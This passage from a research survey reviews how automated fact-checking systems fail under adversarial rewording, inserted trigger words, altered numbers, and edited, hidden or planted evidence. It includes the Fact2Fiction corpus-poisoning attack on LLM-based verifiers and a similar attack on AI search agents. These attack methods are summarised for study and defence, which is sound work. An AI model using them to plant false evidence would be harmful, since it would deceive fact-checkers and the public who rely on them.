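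Real social media posts cause similar problems without any attacker. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested retrievers on climate claims from social media, and the best one returned only 12% of the relevant abstracts in its top five results. On scientific claims written by experts, the best retriever returned 73%. The gap can't be due to informal wording alone, because the climate collection also contains about 76 times as many abstracts.

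Verifiers now handle neutral rewording much better. Leite and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase claims or make them informal without changing the facts. With gold evidence, their three trained verifiers lost between two and four points on FEVER and less than two on FEVEROUS.

### Persuasive and vague wording

Leite and colleagues then asked the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite claims with techniques common in propaganda, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording. An annotator compared 690 of the rewrites with the gold evidence, without seeing the original claims. The team dropped eight of the 23 techniques because at least a fifth of the rewrites using them no longer had the original verdict. Of the rewrites using the other 15 techniques, 90% kept the original verdict, 8% could no longer be verified and under 2% had the opposite verdict.

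The table below shows the verifiers' scores with gold evidence, in percent. The last column shows their scores against an attacker who can query the verifier and pick the most damaging of the 15 rewrites for each claim.

| Verifier and dataset | Original claim | Some words replaced with synonyms | Random persuasive rewrite | Worst of 15 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3 | 84.5 | 76.4 | 16.4 |
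| Llama-3-8B, FEVER | 90.3 | 81.5 | 76.1 | 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B, FEVER | 91.4 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 15.0 |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4 | 85.7 | 72.6 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0 | 82.1 | 76.5 | 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6 | 86.4 | 76.5 | 21.6 |

Even without training on these datasets, Llama-3-8B fell from 89.3% to 77.1% on FEVER after random persuasive rewrites, so that training isn't the cause of the drop.

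The last column probably exaggerates the danger. About one rewrite in ten no longer has its original verdict. If these bad rewrites were spread independently, the chance of finding at least one among a claim's 15 versions would be

$$1-0.902^{15}\approx 0.79.$$

Bad rewrites probably cluster around certain claims, so the real figure should be lower. But an attacker who always picks the version most likely to produce the "wrong" answer will tend to pick versions for which that answer is correct. Someone would have to check the chosen rewrites by hand to learn how much of the collapse is real.

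Some of the original labels are wrong too. One of the team's examples of a successful attack starts from the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. The dataset labels this claim false, but the gold evidence confirms it, so the verifier was correct when it changed its answer to "true" after the rewrite.

When RoBERTa had gold evidence, random persuasive rewrites made it reject true claims much more often than accept false ones. It accepted only 7% of the false FEVER claims that it had previously rejected, and 4% on FEVEROUS, but it rejected 39% and 45% of the true claims that it had previously accepted. Without evidence, it accepted about 31% of the false claims on each dataset, so evidence protects against the error that a spreader of false claims would want.

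Some of the rejections are defensible. A rewrite that begins "Everyone is celebrating" adds an assertion that the evidence doesn't support. The annotator judged only the central fact, and the verifier could answer only true or false, not "insufficient evidence".

Making the wording vague was the most effective way to get false claims accepted. It worked on 38% of the false claims RoBERTa had caught in FEVER and 15% in FEVEROUS. In one example, "Thanksgiving" became "the holiday season", which the evidence contradicts less directly. Vague wording also harmed retrieval the most, because it removes words that are useful for search. BM25's recall fell by more than 50 points on both datasets. Recall for Contriever, which compares meanings instead of matching words, fell by 42 points on FEVER and 45 on FEVEROUS. Repeating part of the claim also misled the verifier fairly often, but it barely affected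 Contriever because the useful search words were still there.

### Inserted trigger words

A trigger is a word that an attacker can add to almost any claim to push a verifier towards a particular wrong verdict. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) searched for triggers in a white-box attack on a RoBERTa verifier.

Many of the strongest triggers were negations, such as "nobody" and "neither". Putting "none" in front of a true claim can make it false, in which case REFUTES is the correct answer. The team therefore ran a second search that also favoured words with little effect on the claim's meaning, as measured by a separate model. They scored the verifier from 0 to 1 by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages across the labels.

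| Claims | No trigger | Trigger chosen only to mislead | Trigger that should also keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 |
| SUPPORTS claims pushed towards REFUTES | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |

Eight of the 18 leading triggers from the first search were negations, compared with one of 18 from the second, which had to preserve each claim's meaning. The near-total failure on SUPPORTS claims mostly disappeared with the second search, so much of it probably came from triggers that changed the correct label. A loss of about ten points remained across all claims.

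A word stuck onto the front of a sentence is also easy to spot. Atanasova and colleagues had GPT-2, an early language model, write complete claims around the triggers, and annotators then checked the results. On 156 such claims with triggers from the second search, the verifier's macro F1 was 0.635, down from 0.866. The drop may partly reflect harder or stranger statements, since these were new claims as well as altered ones. One example is "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region." The verifier received the evidence directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the triggers would also disrupt a retriever.

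### Names, dates and numbers

Changing a name can make the retriever fetch the wrong page. *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) reports that false claims contain irrelevant names more often than true ones do, and that a BERT retriever made more mistakes retrieving evidence against false claims than evidence for true ones. An attacker can make this worse by adding more names, which can cause retrieval to fail even though the correct verdict stays the same.

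Changing a number usually does change the verdict, so a good verifier should respond. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested this on real claims from fact-checking sites. They supplied the evidence and checked the altered claims by hand. Their models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much stronger than those in the experiments above. This table gives accuracies in percent on claims that were originally true, with no solved examples in the prompt:

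| Model | Original, true | Random new number, now false | Range containing the number, still true | Number hidden, counted as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 89.2 | 73.4 | 19.7 |
| o3 | 75.8 | 88.7 | 77.7 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 90.6 | 55.3 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7 | 96.7 | 43.9 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.5 | 89.7 | 61.7 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 86.0 | 87.9 | 78.2 | 12.4 |
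| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3 | 91.1 | 70.2 | 10.8 |

The largest losses came from replacing the number with "#" signs, but the label used to score these claims is doubtful. A claim that a company earned "#######" dollars doesn't contradict evidence that gives the amount. NOT ENOUGH INFO would be a reasonable verdict, but the test allowed only true or false and counted "true" as an error. Adding minus signs also caused large losses. GPT-5 rejected only a third of the claims in which a percentage had been made negative, though the test included just 51 such claims.

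All seven models in the table did well on claims with plainly wrong numbers. Part of this success may come from a tendency to answer "false", since GPT-5 wrongly rejected almost a quarter of the original true claims. This tendency is clearer when a range replaces an exact figure, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning accepted 83% of the original true claims but only 44% of the versions with ranges. The acceptance rates of GPT-5 and o3 hardly changed.

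Some models missed wrong numbers more often when they were written in words than in digits. Llama 3.3 caught 91% of the random replacements but only 69% of the wrong numbers spelled out as words. GPT-5 caught 86% of the spelled-out errors.

Aarnes and Setty also put examples of altered claims in the prompt. This helped models detect false numbers but made some models more likely to reject true claims. For example, the accuracy of Gemini with reasoning enabled fell from 71.5% to 63.1% on unaltered true claims. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in any of these tests of altered claims, so the figures may not hold for later models.

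### Claims that combine facts

The FEVER 2.0 contest of 2019 produced the widest range of difficult claims. Teams first built verification systems, then other teams wrote claims to break them, and finally anyone could submit a repair. The organisers judged between 65% and 85% of the claims in the three qualifying sets of attacks to be correct and properly labelled. Thorne and colleagues give the average results of the eight systems on the valid claims, in percent:

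| Kind of claim | Number of claims | Right verdict | Right verdict and, where required, complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from several pages | 130 | 51.6 | 31.5 |
| Order of events from several pages | 24 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| Rewritten dates | 94 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| Replaced words | 71 | 29.1 | 28.9 |
| Two claims joined together | 50 | 42.5 | 38.3 |
| Comparisons of the size of regions | 38 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
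| Sentences reworded with phrases from other texts | 9 | 43.1 | 0.0 |

The gap between the last two columns helps to locate the failure. For facts from several pages, systems often gave the right verdict without finding all the evidence, so retrieval was a major problem. For claims with replaced words, the two scores are nearly identical, which suggests that the verifier went wrong even when the system had found the evidence. Both retrieval and the verifier failed on the size comparisons, which required a chain of reasoning, for instance that one region is larger than a second because it contains a third that is larger than the second.

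The organisers had no matching set of easier claims, so these figures don't measure drops in accuracy. The table is best read as a record of what the systems of 2019, which predate today's language models, couldn't do.

### A repair that also helped on ordinary claims

Only one team, Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020, *DeSePtion*), submitted a repair. They had written many of the claims that combine facts or manipulate dates, and they knew from earlier work how badly retrieval handled them. Their previous system found all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, but only 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed three or more. They made three changes.

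1. **Document selection.** A neural network ranks the candidate Wikipedia pages one after another, so its choice of a second page can depend on the first. This helps with claims whose evidence is spread over two pages.
2. **Joint prediction.** The system picks evidence sentences one at a time and predicts a verdict after each. Take the claim "Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya". A sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii isn't enough alone, so the first verdict should be NOT ENOUGH INFO. Once the system adds a sentence about the marriage, the verdict should become REFUTES. The final answer averages the predictions from several steps.
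3. **Date handling.** Simple rules do the arithmetic. If a claim says that something was true "3 years after 2009", the rules turn this into 2012 and compare it with the date in the evidence.

The repaired system's FEVER score rose from 67.08% to 68.80% on ordinary test claims and from 32.92% to 36.61% on the contest's attacks. Much of the gain came from better retrieval. On ordinary development claims, evidence recall rose from 87.5% to 90.8% and verdict accuracy from 74.6% to 76.7%. On the contest's development claims, removing the date rules lowered the FEVER score by about 1.5 points. Removing the document ranking as well lowered the score by another two points and recall by five points.

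The effects on the team's own attacks were uneven:

| Kind of claim | Verdict accuracy, before and after | Evidence recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims joined together | 17.0% → 40.7% | 92.0% → 92.0% |
| Claim with an unverifiable detail added | 48.0% → 80.0% | not applicable |
| Rewritten dates | 31.0% → 53.5% | 79.6% → 79.6% |
| Ambiguous names | 70.8% → 79.2% | 62.5% → 79.2% |
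| Replaced words | 33.3% → 29.8% | 65.7% → 75.7% |
| Facts from several pages | 55.8% → 33.7% | 29.1% → 45.4% |
| Order of events from several pages | 3.3% → 3.3% | 10.3% → 13.8% |

On claims that combine facts from several pages, the system found much more evidence than the old one but gave far fewer correct verdicts. Hidey and colleagues suspect that it had learned patterns in the claims or labels instead of how the evidence relates to the claim. Some of the old system's accuracy may also have been luck, since it had complete evidence for fewer than a third of these claims.

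Hidey and colleagues wrote these attacks before designing the repair, so the gains may not carry over to attacks they hadn't anticipated. They acknowledge that a pipeline like theirs may need a separate fix for each new kind of attack. Even so, the repair improved performance on both adversarial and ordinary claims, because missing evidence was partly the same problem in both.

Missing evidence remained a problem in 2026. Usmanova and colleagues found that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy on unaltered claims by 14 to 22 points. The systems they tested included Llama 3.1 and the top two entries from a 2025 fact-checking contest.

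## What happens when the evidence is altered, incomplete or planted?

An attacker may be able to change the text that a system checks a claim against without changing the claim itself. FEVER systems rely on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and newer systems search the open web. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) cites real cases in which people deleted political scandals from Wikipedia or changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". Even without an attacker, a source may be incomplete or a search may miss the right page.

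Take the false claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed *Bullitt*. REFUTES is the right answer about the film, but it doesn't always fit the text that reaches the verifier:

| Change to the evidence | Verdict that fits the text supplied | Where the error arises |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden: the retriever misses the film's article | NOT ENOUGH INFO | Retriever |
| Edited: the article now credits D'Antoni as director | SUPPORTS | The source, even if both components work as designed |
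| Incomplete: the article no longer names the director | NOT ENOUGH INFO | Verifier, if it still answers REFUTES |
| Planted: a false article sits beside the true one | No FEVER label covers conflicting evidence | Retriever, verifier or both |

When evidence has been hidden or edited, a verifier that correctly reads the text it is given will reach the wrong verdict on the claim. A verifier that answers REFUTES to a false claim when the evidence is incomplete is right about the claim, but the evidence doesn't support its answer. Experiments differ in which of these they count as a mistake, so some of their accuracy figures are hard to compare.

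### True evidence that the system no longer finds

Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked several FEVER systems, mainly KGAT, a BERT-based system whose retriever passes the five best sentences to the verifier. They altered up to five relevant sentences per claim. In one method, they replaced characters with look-alikes, so the text still looked normal to a person. In another, they chose a paraphrase that left out the detail the claim depended on. For example, an article names the two hosts of the television show *Weekly Idol*, but the paraphrase mentions only "a comedian and a rapper".

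The table gives KGAT's accuracy, how often its retriever returned the altered sentences, and how many of the changed verdicts became NOT ENOUGH INFO, all in percent:

| Change to the relevant sentences | True claims | False claims | Altered sentences retrieved | Changed to NOT ENOUGH INFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 71.2 | – | – |
| Few look-alike characters, chosen to mislead a verifier | 39.6 | 50.3 | 55.2 | 83.6 |
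| More look-alike characters, chosen to mislead a retriever | 25.9 | 42.6 | 16.5 | 90.1 |
| Paraphrase without the key detail | 51.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 83.8 |

In the second kind of look-alike attack, the retriever missed most of the altered sentences, returning only about one in six. In the first kind, more than half still reached the verifier, which apparently couldn't process them properly. A person could still read them, so NOT ENOUGH INFO was a mistake there. After a successful paraphrase, though, NOT ENOUGH INFO is the correct verdict for the altered sentence, and is wrong only when judged against the original article.

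Changing a single sentence caused most of the drop in accuracy. The first kind of look-alike attack reduced accuracy across true and false claims from about 80% to 53.7% when it could change one sentence, and to 45.0% when it could change five. Most FEVER claims depend on one sentence, so there is often no other evidence to use.

The attacks failed almost completely when the original sentence stayed in the collection beside the altered copy. Accuracy under the first look-alike attack was then 88.3% on true claims and 70.6% on false ones, within a percentage point of normal. An attacker trying to hide a fact from a system like this has to alter every copy the retriever might find.

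### Edits that change the meaning

An edited passage is usually easy to retrieve because it is still about the claim's subject. Abdelnabi and Fritz used a language model to rewrite refuting sentences so that they agreed with the false claim. When the rewrites replaced the originals, the accuracy of the verification model KGAT on false claims fell from 71.2% to 49.2%. Abdelnabi and Fritz counted a SUPPORTS verdict as an error even when the rewritten evidence did support the claim.

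Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay rewarded the opposite behaviour in their contrastive pairs, where a verifier should change its answer when the evidence changes. Both scoring rules are reasonable, since theirs measures whether the verifier uses its evidence and the other measures whether the whole system protects users from a corrupted source. A verifier that follows its evidence closely will do badly on the second measure unless another part of the system detects the corruption.

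This ambiguity affects the most recent study of edited evidence, *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, November 2026). Shah tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a professional fact-checking article, from which GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, changing details in those similar sentences, and replacing sentences with unrelated ones. Shah applied each kind of damage to 40% of the targeted sentences in one version and 70% in another.

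Changing details in the evidence reduced accuracy the most. Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80.00% to 22.11% with the 40% version and to 16.84% with the 70% version. In German, it fell from 70.53% to 30.53% and 24.21%, respectively. Deleting sentences reduced accuracy less. Llama scored 55.79% in English when 40% of the sentences most similar to the claim were deleted. Adding unrelated sentences had little effect at the lower setting, where Llama's accuracy in German fell from 70.53% to 66.84%.

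The drop to 16.84% doesn't show that Llama misread the evidence. Shah assigned no new labels after the edits, and describes counting only "Refuted" as correct. If an edit removes the contradiction between the article and the claim, "Supported" or "Not Enough Evidence" may be the right answer for the edited text. The deletions have the same problem. These scores mainly measure how often a verdict stays the same after the evidence is changed, and nobody checked how often the remaining evidence still justified that verdict.

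Shah also had two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, grade the explanations by how well they used the evidence supplied. Under the 70% edits, the average score DeepSeek gave Llama's English explanations fell from 19 to 15.5 out of 25, while accuracy fell by 63 percentage points. Shah suggests that the graders may underestimate the damage. Another possible explanation is that Llama often reasoned acceptably from altered facts.

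In English, 181 of the 190 claims are labelled "Refuted", so a program that always gave that answer would score 95%, well above Llama's score with undamaged evidence. The reported percentages are also consistent with scoring all 190 claims, although Shah describes using only the refuted ones. In German, 70.53% corresponds to 134 correct answers out of 190, but only 109 claims are labelled "Refuted". Either some of the correct answers came from claims with other labels, or the scoring counted "Refuted" as correct for those claims.

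Language made a large difference even when the evidence was intact. Llama scored 24.74% in Greek and 17.89% in Romanian, while Qwen scored 46.84% and 34.21%. Machine translation into English raised Llama's scores to 64.21% and 50.53%. Shah didn't test larger models as verifiers, so the study can't show whether current leading models would do better in any of the four languages.

### A missing detail

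Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, removed parts of the evidence for claims from FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, whose claims need two to four sentences of evidence. They deleted either a whole sentence or an optional phrase, such as a date or an adverb, so that the remaining text was still grammatical. Three annotators then judged whether the remaining evidence was sufficient, and their agreement was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

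The resulting test set, SufficientFacts, has 3,000 cases. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had all given the right verdict on each claim before the deletion. Atanasova and colleagues chose equal numbers of cases in which all three models considered the remaining evidence sufficient, all three considered it insufficient, or they disagreed:

| Judgement of the three models | Cases | Cases that people judged insufficient |
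|---|---|---|
| All found the evidence sufficient | 1,000 | 430 |
| Models disagreed | 1,000 | 823 |
| All found the evidence insufficient | 1,000 | 972 |

The models were nearly always right when they agreed that evidence was missing, but much less reliable when they agreed that none was. They did worst when whole sentences were deleted from the evidence in HoVer. People judged the evidence insufficient in 156 of the 200 such cases where all three models had judged it sufficient. The overall 43% isn't a natural error rate, because the team fixed the size of each group in advance.

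The models detected missing adverbs least often, at 21%, and missing dates most often, at 63%. One claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. When "heavily" is removed from the evidence, the remaining text no longer establishes how much he revised it, but nearly every other word still matches the claim. A model that misses an omission like this has misread the evidence, even if its verdict happens to be true.

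Atanasova and colleagues then trained the models to recognize when evidence was missing, using examples that needed no new human labels. They deleted parts of the training evidence and kept what remained as an example of insufficient evidence only if the two other models agreed that it was insufficient. They also made examples by adding a distracting sentence to the full evidence, which should not change the verdict, and by using that sentence alone as insufficient evidence.

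They used these examples in two ways. With augmented data, they simply added the examples to the training set with the appropriate labels. With contrastive training, they added a term to the training objective that makes the model's internal representation of the original evidence more similar to the version with the distractor and less similar to the insufficient versions. The table gives BERT's macro F1 scores out of 100:

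| Dataset and test | Ordinary training | Contrastive training | Augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, ordinary test | 87.16 | 87.62 | 87.86 |
| FEVER, deleted evidence | 59.51 | 65.79 | 67.18 |
| HoVer, ordinary test | 80.75 | 81.82 | 81.87 |
| HoVer, deleted evidence | 58.15 | 74.91 | 74.98 |
| VitaminC, ordinary test | 82.26 | 83.00 | 83.56 |
| VitaminC, deleted evidence | 58.51 | 62.34 | 72.93 |

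With augmented data, BERT's score for noticing missing evidence on HoVer rose by 16.83 points, the largest gain for any single model. Its ordinary scores also rose slightly. However, HoVer has only two labels and groups refuted claims with claims that lack enough evidence under "not supported", so a model can improve on it without learning to tell missing evidence from contradictory evidence.

The benefit was inconsistent in another test, where the team gave each model evidence that belonged to a different claim. Augmented data raised RoBERTa's accuracy in rejecting this evidence on FEVER from 81.88% to 94.73%, but lowered ALBERT's on VitaminC from 80.69% to 75.69%.

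Larger models haven't solved the problem through size alone, as Llama-3.1-8B's results in the deletion experiment by Deng, Cao and colleagues showed.

### False passages beside true ones

In 2022, Du, Bosselut and Manning, in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, measured what happens when fabricated articles enter the collection and the true ones stay. They used Grover, an early model for writing news articles, to produce ten articles per claim. For FEVER, this added 995,829 passages to about 5.4 million, or roughly 16% of the combined collection. The test included only claims labelled REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO, and three systems had these accuracies in percent:

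| Evidence available | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 73.05 | 70.76 | 75.92 |
| Wikipedia and planted text, at most one planted sentence retrieved | 34.80 | 34.08 | 60.93 |
| Wikipedia and planted text, no limit | 28.59 | 29.02 | 51.86 |
| Planted text only | 21.18 | 23.43 | 29.05 |

One planted sentence harmed CorefBERT and KGAT nearly as much as an unlimited number did. Most of the harm came from what the verifier did with the false sentences, rather than from their pushing true sentences out of the five places. When Du and colleagues replaced the planted sentences with random ones from Wikipedia, KGAT's loss shrank from 30 points to under 7 on false claims, and from 53 points to under 8 on NOT ENOUGH INFO claims.

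The retriever still had a large influence. Under the full attack, MLA's accuracy on false claims fell from 78.71% to 71.84%, but it was 23.42% when MLA's verifier received sentences from KGAT's retriever instead. KGAT's retriever retrieved more planted text (62.5% of sentences, compared with 50.1%), but that difference seems too small to explain the whole drop. Du and colleagues suspect that verifiers adapt during training to the kind of evidence their own retriever supplies.

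Having the real articles available helped MLA far more than KGAT. On false claims, MLA scored 71.84% with the real articles and 29.76% with only planted text, while KGAT scored 42.45% and 31.47%. Both systems lost much more accuracy on claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, for which Wikipedia contained little to contradict the fabricated articles. KGAT's accuracy on those claims fell from 69.01% to 15.59%.

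Some of that last drop depends on how a correct answer is defined. A NOT ENOUGH INFO claim isn't known to be false, so SUPPORTS is a reasonable answer when a planted article confirms it. About a fifth of the claims also had a Grover article that repeated the claim word for word, which makes the attack easier than it would be for someone who didn't know the exact wording.

The amount of planted text did not predict the damage well. For comparison, Du and colleagues gave the FEVER systems 74 million passages of real online news, and accuracy fell by only about three or four points. The systems seldom selected sentences from these articles, which weren't aimed at any particular claim, and few people publish arguments about typical FEVER claims.

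In the two smaller collections, planted text outnumbered real text. SciFact had about four fabricated documents for every real abstract, and three systems' scores for labelling abstracts fell from 51–58 to 26–41. CovidFact had nearly three fabricated documents for every real one, and accuracy on false claims fell from 83.8% to 69.4%. People also had trouble spotting the fabrications, with paid annotators identifying only 23.6% of the planted sentences in a test with FEVER evidence.

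Abdelnabi and Fritz needed much less text, adding only two sentences per claim and leaving the true evidence in place. They chose these from several candidates because another model rated them as supporting the claim. KGAT's accuracy on false claims fell from 71.2% to 38.4%, and adding just one sentence lowered it to 44%. Without the selection step, accuracy was 51.2% when the true sentence remained and 49.2% when the false one replaced it, so keeping the true sentence gave KGAT almost no protection.

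Getting true claims rejected by planting false evidence was much harder. Du and colleagues tried it on 100 true claims with manually written counterclaims, and accuracy rose from 92% to 93%. Grover often generated text that agreed with the original claim instead of the counterclaim. Abdelnabi and Fritz had limited success in lowering accuracy on 150 true claims. In one case, three of the five retrieved sentences attributed the film *Soul Food* to the wrong studio, but KGAT still predicted SUPPORTS.

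Abdelnabi and Fritz offer an explanation for this other than robustness. KGAT had never trained on contradictory evidence, and it may simply have checked whether any sentence agreed with the claim. This would explain why it accepted true claims despite planted contradictions and false claims when a planted sentence agreed with them, though the experiments don't test the explanation directly.

### Systems that split a claim into questions

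The systems in these older experiments compared a claim with a few sentences. Newer systems use a language model to divide the claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the answers. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied two of them: InFact, which won a 2024 fact-checking contest, and DEFAME, which plans new searches as it goes.

Splitting a claim into smaller questions gives some protection by itself. One example is the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. False passages written for the whole claim might describe friends who remember the letter. But one of the smaller questions is who first published the story, and searching for the answer leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website. The planted passages don't address this question, so the system can still reach the right verdict.

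The Fact2Fiction attack gets around this by predicting the smaller questions and planting passages for each. It also uses the explanation that the system publishes with its original verdict to identify the facts that mattered most. The attacker needs no access to the system's internals but must be able to submit the claim first and add text to the collection.

He and colleagues tested the attack on real claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset that supplies web pages collected through Google for each claim. A claim had 823 clean passages on average, so planting 1% meant adding about eight short passages and 8% meant about 66. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini. The table counts only claims that a system judged correctly before the attack. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of verdicts that reversed between supported and refuted, and the second is the percentage that became wrong in any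 way.

| System and amount planted | Older attack on the whole claim | Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Single search, 1% | 42.4 / 63.4 | 43.4 / 68.3 |
| Single search, 8% | 57.4 / 70.6 | 65.7 / 85.3 |
| DEFAME, 1% | 33.5 / 47.6 | 42.4 / 55.8 |
| DEFAME, 8% | 42.4 / 53.9 | 63.6 / 74.7 |
| InFact, 1% | 35.8 / 53.6 | 46.0 / 65.3 |
| InFact, 8% | 45.3 / 64.2 | 59.9 / 77.0 |

Both retrieval and the language model contributed to these failures. At 8%, planted passages made up 95% of what DEFAME retrieved, so the attack displaced nearly all the true evidence as well as adding false evidence. At 1%, only a quarter of the passages InFact retrieved were planted, yet 46% of its verdicts reversed because the language model followed those passages even though most of the evidence was clean.

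DEFAME's resistance to planted evidence depended heavily on which language model it used. With 1% planted, 55.8% of its verdicts became wrong with GPT-4o-mini, 41.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 30.6% with DeepSeek-V3. With 8%, DeepSeek-V3 still gave the right verdict on nearly half the claims, although 90% of its retrieved text was false. Its training data may have helped, since the claims come from published fact-checks that it could have included. If so, this resistance might not extend to new claims.

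Two features of the set-up probably exaggerate the danger. The language models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary between runs, so some verdicts may have changed by chance. The systems also searched a stored collection by similarity of meaning, so a planted passage could rank as high as a page from an established newspaper. On the live web, an attacker would first have to get false pages into a search engine's results.

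All three models are now old, and tests of newer ones are scarce. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, find that research on language models as the weak point of verification systems is limited but growing. *GPE* (2026) introduces a fact-checking test in which researchers can vary the amount of planted evidence. In an experiment reported in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), planted text made up 3.1% to 7.4% of the collection but up to 35.2% of the top search results.

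Planted evidence can mislead even when it is true. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes an attack that misleads question-answering AI search agents with accurate passages about a closely related question that has a different answer. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 at most. These agents were answering questions rather than checking claims, but a verifier could make the same mistake with a true statement about the wrong year or person.

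## Must a more robust verifier be less accurate on ordinary claims?

A more robust verifier is not always less accurate on ordinary claims. Hidey and colleagues' repaired system and Atanasova and colleagues' training on missing evidence both raised scores on ordinary inputs as well as harder ones. But many methods do lower ordinary accuracy, for one or more of three reasons. The benchmark may contain a shortcut, so a verifier loses points when it stops using it. The training method may waste examples the verifier could have learned from. Or further training may overwrite what the verifier had already learned. Only the first loss follows from the data, and better training could in principle avoid the other two.

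### When a cue beats the evidence

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims. A verifier that reads the evidence reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. A cue in the claim's wording, such as "did not", points to the right verdict 85% of the time. For claims with a given label, the cue's errors are independent of the reading errors. This is what happens on average with 100 claims:

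| | Benchmark | Symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cue and evidence reading both right | 68 | 40 |
| Only the cue right | 17 | 10 |
| Only the evidence reading right | 12 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 |

Following the cue scores 85% on the benchmark and following the evidence scores 80%. They disagree on 29 claims, and the cue is right on 17 of those, so combining them doesn't help and the best rule for the benchmark is to ignore the evidence. On symmetric pairs, following the cue scores 50%, while following the evidence still scores 80%. A verifier that switches from the cue to the evidence therefore loses five percentage points on the benchmark and gains 30 on the symmetric pairs.

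Now suppose evidence reading improves to 90%. The evidence wins most of the disagreements, so the best benchmark rule is to follow it, and the verifier scores 90% on both tests. The conflict has disappeared although the benchmark still contains the cue. If the cue is right with probability $c$ and evidence reading with probability $e$, the price of giving up the cue is

$$\max(0,\;c-e).$$

This example assumes that every claim contains a cue, that all labels are correct and that evidence reading works as well on symmetric pairs as on the benchmark. It also assumes, unrealistically, that reading is equally reliable on every claim. Suppose the 90% reading accuracy averages 100% on half the claims and 80% on the other half, and the verifier can identify the harder half. Using the cue on that half would raise its benchmark score to 92.5% but lower its symmetric score to 75%. Better reading weakens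 the incentive to use a shortcut but may not remove it on difficult claims.

FEVER shows a similar pattern. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* re-weighted the training examples to weaken give-away phrases, and ordinary accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.6% for BERT and from 80.8% to 76.0% for ESIM. The paper attributes the loss to cues that the development claims share with the training claims. BERT, the stronger model, lost less, as the example would predict. But two models are weak evidence, and re-weighting could also have harmed training in other ways.

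Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, describe this conflict for machine learning in general. A model can improve its accuracy on a fixed dataset by using any correlation that helps prediction, but to be robust it must rely on correlations that hold when conditions change. They argue that developers can reduce the conflict by working out which features determine the answer and which are only correlated with it. Data alone usually can't distinguish the two. In claim verification, the definition of the task largely does, because the correct label depends on how the claim relates to the evidence, so words like "did not" can't justify a verdict by themselves.

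### Do real claims contain the same shortcut?

Losing five benchmark points matters only if the cue also works on the claims people will submit. In the example, dropping the cue makes the system less accurate in use if the cue is right on more than 80% of real claims. If the cue is no better than chance on those claims, dropping it raises accuracy by 30 points.

Real claims do contain cues. Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple model that uses only which words a claim contains. Its macro F1 beat random guessing by 26.7 points on climate claims from social media (ClimateCheck), 15.0 on another set of real climate claims (ClimateFEVER), 13.7 on AVeriTeC and 6.5 on the expert-written claims of SciFact. On ClimateCheck, Llama 3.1 70B scored 53.9% from the claim alone but only 34.5% with retrieved evidence, because the retrieved evidence was so poor. A system that relied on that evidence would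 score lower than one that ignored it.

However, a verifier trained on FEVER may learn different cues. FEVER's strongest cues are negations that annotators added, while those in the Chinese dataset CHEF were topics. In some collections, the shortcut is in the evidence. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021) reports that, on two sets of political claims, models most often did best when they were given only the evidence. The shortcut can also differ between fact-checking sites. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) compares a claim-only model with an evidence-only model. On claims from Snopes, the claim-only model did better. Even when the evidence leaked the verdict, the evidence-only model only matched it on accuracy and had a lower macro F1. On claims from PolitiFact, the claim-only model did much worse.

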